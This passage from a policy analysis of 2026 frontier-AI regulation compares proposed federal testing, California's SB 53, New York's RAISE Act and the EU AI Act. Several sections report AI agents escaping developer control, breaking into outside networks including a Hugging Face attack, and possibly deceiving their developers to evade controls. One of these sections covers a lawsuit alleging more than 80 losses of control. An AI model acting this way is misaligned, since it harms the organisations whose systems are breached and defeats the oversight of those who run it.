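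Testing before release burdens open developers more. After a bad result, a company selling access can add filters or restrict its customers, while one that wants to publish the weights may have to retrain the model or cancel the release. The burden is greater because published weights are more dangerous, but the government could reduce the cost by testing open models for free.

### Too much power in one agency

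An agency that can block a model can also abuse that power, and the events of June made this a practical concern. Warner was one of the five Democratic senators who wrote to the White House in August, and his office announced the letter as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A law that gave the same officials a stronger power without more procedural safeguards would hardly have reassured the senators.

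The government has already shown it can stop a model without a law requiring tests. A statute could confine that power by requiring a published standard, written reasons and a prompt hearing. The draft from the Senate talks includes an appeal to a federal court, but this would help a developer only if the court acted quickly, because the model would be obsolete after a year.

Congress could also have one body test models and another decide whether to block them. The testers would then have less reason to skew results to fit a decision already made. A law should also let officials require guardrails but not require their removal, which the Pentagon sought from Anthropic in February.

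### Who would do the work?

Before the June order, two new frontier models came out each month. At that pace, an agency that had 45 days to review each model would have about three under review at any time. If each review needed a team of 15, the agency would need 45 full-time testers, slightly more than the Institute for Progress estimates CAISI's entire 2026 budget would pay for. Amodei's plan would add checks before training and internal use, though licensed outside testers could do some of the work.

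Compulsory testing would require enough government testers, and Congress decides how many there are. Opponents can reasonably argue that testing should not be compulsory during a shortage, which would cause delays or careless reviews. Careless hacking tests have already harmed bystanders. A bill could start with access and incident reports, which need fewer staff, and add the power to block releases only once the agency had the money, sealed test environments and a published method. Developers could pay a fee for each review, as drug companies do at the Food and Drug Administration. A fee of $2 million for each of 24 models a year would raise $48 million, several times CAISI's annual appropriation. The fee for each model would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

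### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. A spokesperson for Schumer said AI would be a top priority for the new Senate majority. Bills that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Cruz will also lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has waited since September 2025.

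Other obstacles remain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", though he signed the voluntary accord two weeks later.

Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and that a bipartisan bill is possible but unlikely. But Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who also spoke to Stanton, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may be willing to work with Democrats. Hawley and Obernolte, both Republicans, had proposed bills for mandatory federal oversight before the election, which gives her view some support.

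A weaker law may be easier to pass. In September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed disclosure requirements that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Such a bill could attract Republicans who dislike having officials approve models, but it would give the government no new power to stop a model's release.

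## Duties already in law: California, New York and the European Union

American developers already have some binding safety duties, though none come from Congress. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's starts on January 1, 2027. The European Union has regulated general-purpose models since 2025, and in August 2026 it gained the power to fine companies that break the rules.

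### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Exactly a year earlier he had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Biden's order used the same figure. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company must publish a few basic facts about its frontier model and report serious incidents, but the law sets fines only for large developers.

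A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including how it:

- decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous
- chooses guardrails for such a model
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights
- manages risks from using its models internally.

The framework covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

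By the day it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card, and it may report that no outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models.

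SB 53 does not set a test score that a model must meet before release. Suppose a company's framework promises extra guardrails for any model that breaks into a well-defended test network in more than half its attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time can go on sale without them. If the next model succeeds 60% of the time, the company must add the guardrails, raise its threshold to, say, 70%, or risk a fine. If it raises the threshold, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so on a strict reading it could make the change on June 1, release the model on June 2 and publish both documents by July 1.

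OpenAI's clause about adjusting its requirements in response to less careful rivals also seems compatible with the law, as long as the published framework includes it.

The largest fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. The attorney general also has to discover the violation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own rules, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Those audits would have helped uncover violations, but the final law leaves them out. It relies more on employees, and it bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation.

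### Would the 2026 break-ins have counted?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI might seem to have missed the 15-day deadline, since it delayed for at least 29 days over the Medicare breach.

But the law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, but such risks must involve dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

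Nobody has reported physical injuries from the break-ins of 2026, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. Some of the agents may have deceived their developers, but a company could argue that most of these cases were not reportable. That is a serious gap in a law meant to warn officials early. A hospital would want the state to hear about an agent that broke into its network, even if the agent did no damage. The legislature could close this gap by adding any unauthorised entry into someone else's systems to the list of reportable incidents.

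### New York's RAISE Act and the ban that disappeared

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Much like the bill Newsom had vetoed, it barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. In her memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the new version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the original article with one largely copied from California's law and drops the ban.

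Hochul had a point, because a developer can't look up what "unreasonable" means for a model that no one has used yet. But the draft from the US Senate talks uses the same standard, and courts routinely apply it to other products. New York could have kept the ban and told an agency to define the term.

New York's amendments to the RAISE Act also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer now faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

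Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the two laws still differ in a few important ways. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened, while California gives them 15 days. Both laws define an incident the same way, so the break-ins of 2026 might not have qualified in New York either. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will administer New York's law. It can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, which may let it fill gaps without a new statute.

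The act still contains one ban. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and does not address the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a thousandth of the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

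Registration opened in the autumn, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office must publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders will at least be able to see which developers have not registered.

Supporters of tougher rules already want a second version of New York's RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on AI companies' computing resources. Illinois has gone part of the way with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. It requires a yearly independent audit of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The White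 House accord also promises outside auditors, but Illinois requires the audits by law and sets a schedule for them.

### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so an American company can avoid it only by giving up European customers. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws.

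The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The EU AI Act's model evaluation requirement is the closest existing rule to mandatory testing for American developers. California, by contrast, requires a company to publish the results of whatever assessments its own framework calls for.

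In 2025, independent experts drew up a code of practice that fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company decides beforehand how much of each risk it will accept and goes ahead only if the model stays within those limits. It must also send the European Commission a report on the model around the time of release and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

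Even in Europe, a company sets the standard its own model must meet, but it has to defend that standard to a regulator that can disagree. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the Act, it can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can impose the same fine on a developer that refuses access to its model, whereas Trump's June order has no penalty for refusal.

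| Question | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties? | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Which tests count? | Those in the company's own framework | Up-to-date evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| Who tests? | The company, which must disclose any outside help | The company, usually with outsiders under the code; the Commission can also evaluate |
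| At what stage? | Results by the day of release; regular summaries on internal use | Before release and throughout the model's life |
| What follows a bad result? | Whatever the framework promises | The company must reduce the risk; the Commission can require fixes or withdrawal |

The Act doesn't require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and it sets no waiting period for officials to examine the model first. It is less clear how far its duties apply to a research model that a company never offers in Europe, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

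Lawmakers changed the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. The main delays are to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

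### What the laws have done so far

Nobody can show yet that these laws have made a model safer. The leading developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, so the existence of a framework is poor evidence of the law's effect. The legislature complained that not all companies reported consistently or in enough detail.

Incident reports won't resolve the question soon. California exempts them from its public records law, and its first summary, with the companies' names removed, is due on January 1, 2027. New York's is due a year later. A yearly total may show whether companies are reporting anything, but outsiders can't use it to check whether a particular company left something out.

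The release reports are public, but a report with little detail can still be legal. SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments that the company's framework calls for, so a report can leave out a subject that the framework doesn't cover. The gaps that Mowshowitz and cheema criticised in the system card for Mythos 5.2 therefore don't necessarily break the law.

In Europe, the duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year, the European Commission's AI Office held technical talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission says these talks remain its "first tool of choice". They may well improve the companies' work, much as Britain's institute improved OpenAI's biological safeguards, but they are private, so outsiders can't tell what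 has changed.

The most forceful state action came in November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

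The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the count is right, an investigation with subpoenas uncovered losses of control that the state's incident reporting had not made public.

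The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53, especially since the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The older laws also offer a stronger remedy. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework.

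### The order against state laws

President Trump tried to stop most state regulation of AI before any of this enforcement began. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs officials to act against burdensome state laws until one exists.

The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of those it considered worst. States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider making other grants conditional on a state not enforcing its law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting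 state rules.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But Commerce's list also had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge. The order suggests three arguments, including that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states and that federal regulations already override them. The Supreme Court made the first argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pigs were raised in other states. The second looks weak for frontier models, because the federal testing scheme is voluntary and its framework is secret.

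Free speech is probably the best argument against SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about contested risks. California could answer that reporting the result of a hacking test is much more like listing a food's ingredients. The state would find it harder to defend requiring a company's views on catastrophe than requiring its test results.

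The threat to withhold money may work faster than a lawsuit, since a state has to decide whether a safety law is worth losing a grant. But agencies generally need authority from Congress to attach such conditions to grants, and the order limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows.

The order didn't stop states from regulating AI. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that they were regulating it more than they had six months earlier. Illinois signed its law the following month, and New York went ahead with registration in the autumn.

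### One national rule, or state laws until there is one

The administration's argument that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, is a weak objection to the frontier laws as they stand. Their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York rewrote its act to match California's, so one framework could satisfy both. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will generally meet California's 15-day deadline too.

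The case for a national rule gets stronger as states add to their laws. Illinois lawmakers want audits, and New York may limit computing resources. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest legislature could set policy for people who never voted for it. The dangers also cross state lines, and federal agencies have classified information and expert testers that a state's financial regulator lacks.

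None of that explains why the state laws should be removed before Congress replaces them. If a court struck down SB 53 and the RAISE Act first, frontier developers could stop publishing risk assessments in the United States without breaking either law. Pritzker made a similar point when he signed the Illinois bill, saying that Congress and the President ought to pass such a law but have "so far been unwilling" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

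Many state officials would welcome federal rules. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). It is harder to decide whether a federal law should replace the state laws or set a minimum. One House draft pairs new disclosure duties with a three-year ban on state laws that target the development of AI models, as Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The disclosure duties at least offer something in exchange for the ban, but states could not respond if a new danger appeared during those three years.

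The California and New York laws already allow each state to accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own, if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. The same approach could work for safety frameworks and release reports. State duties would remain in force until a federal standard was strict enough to replace them, and developers would then follow one national standard.
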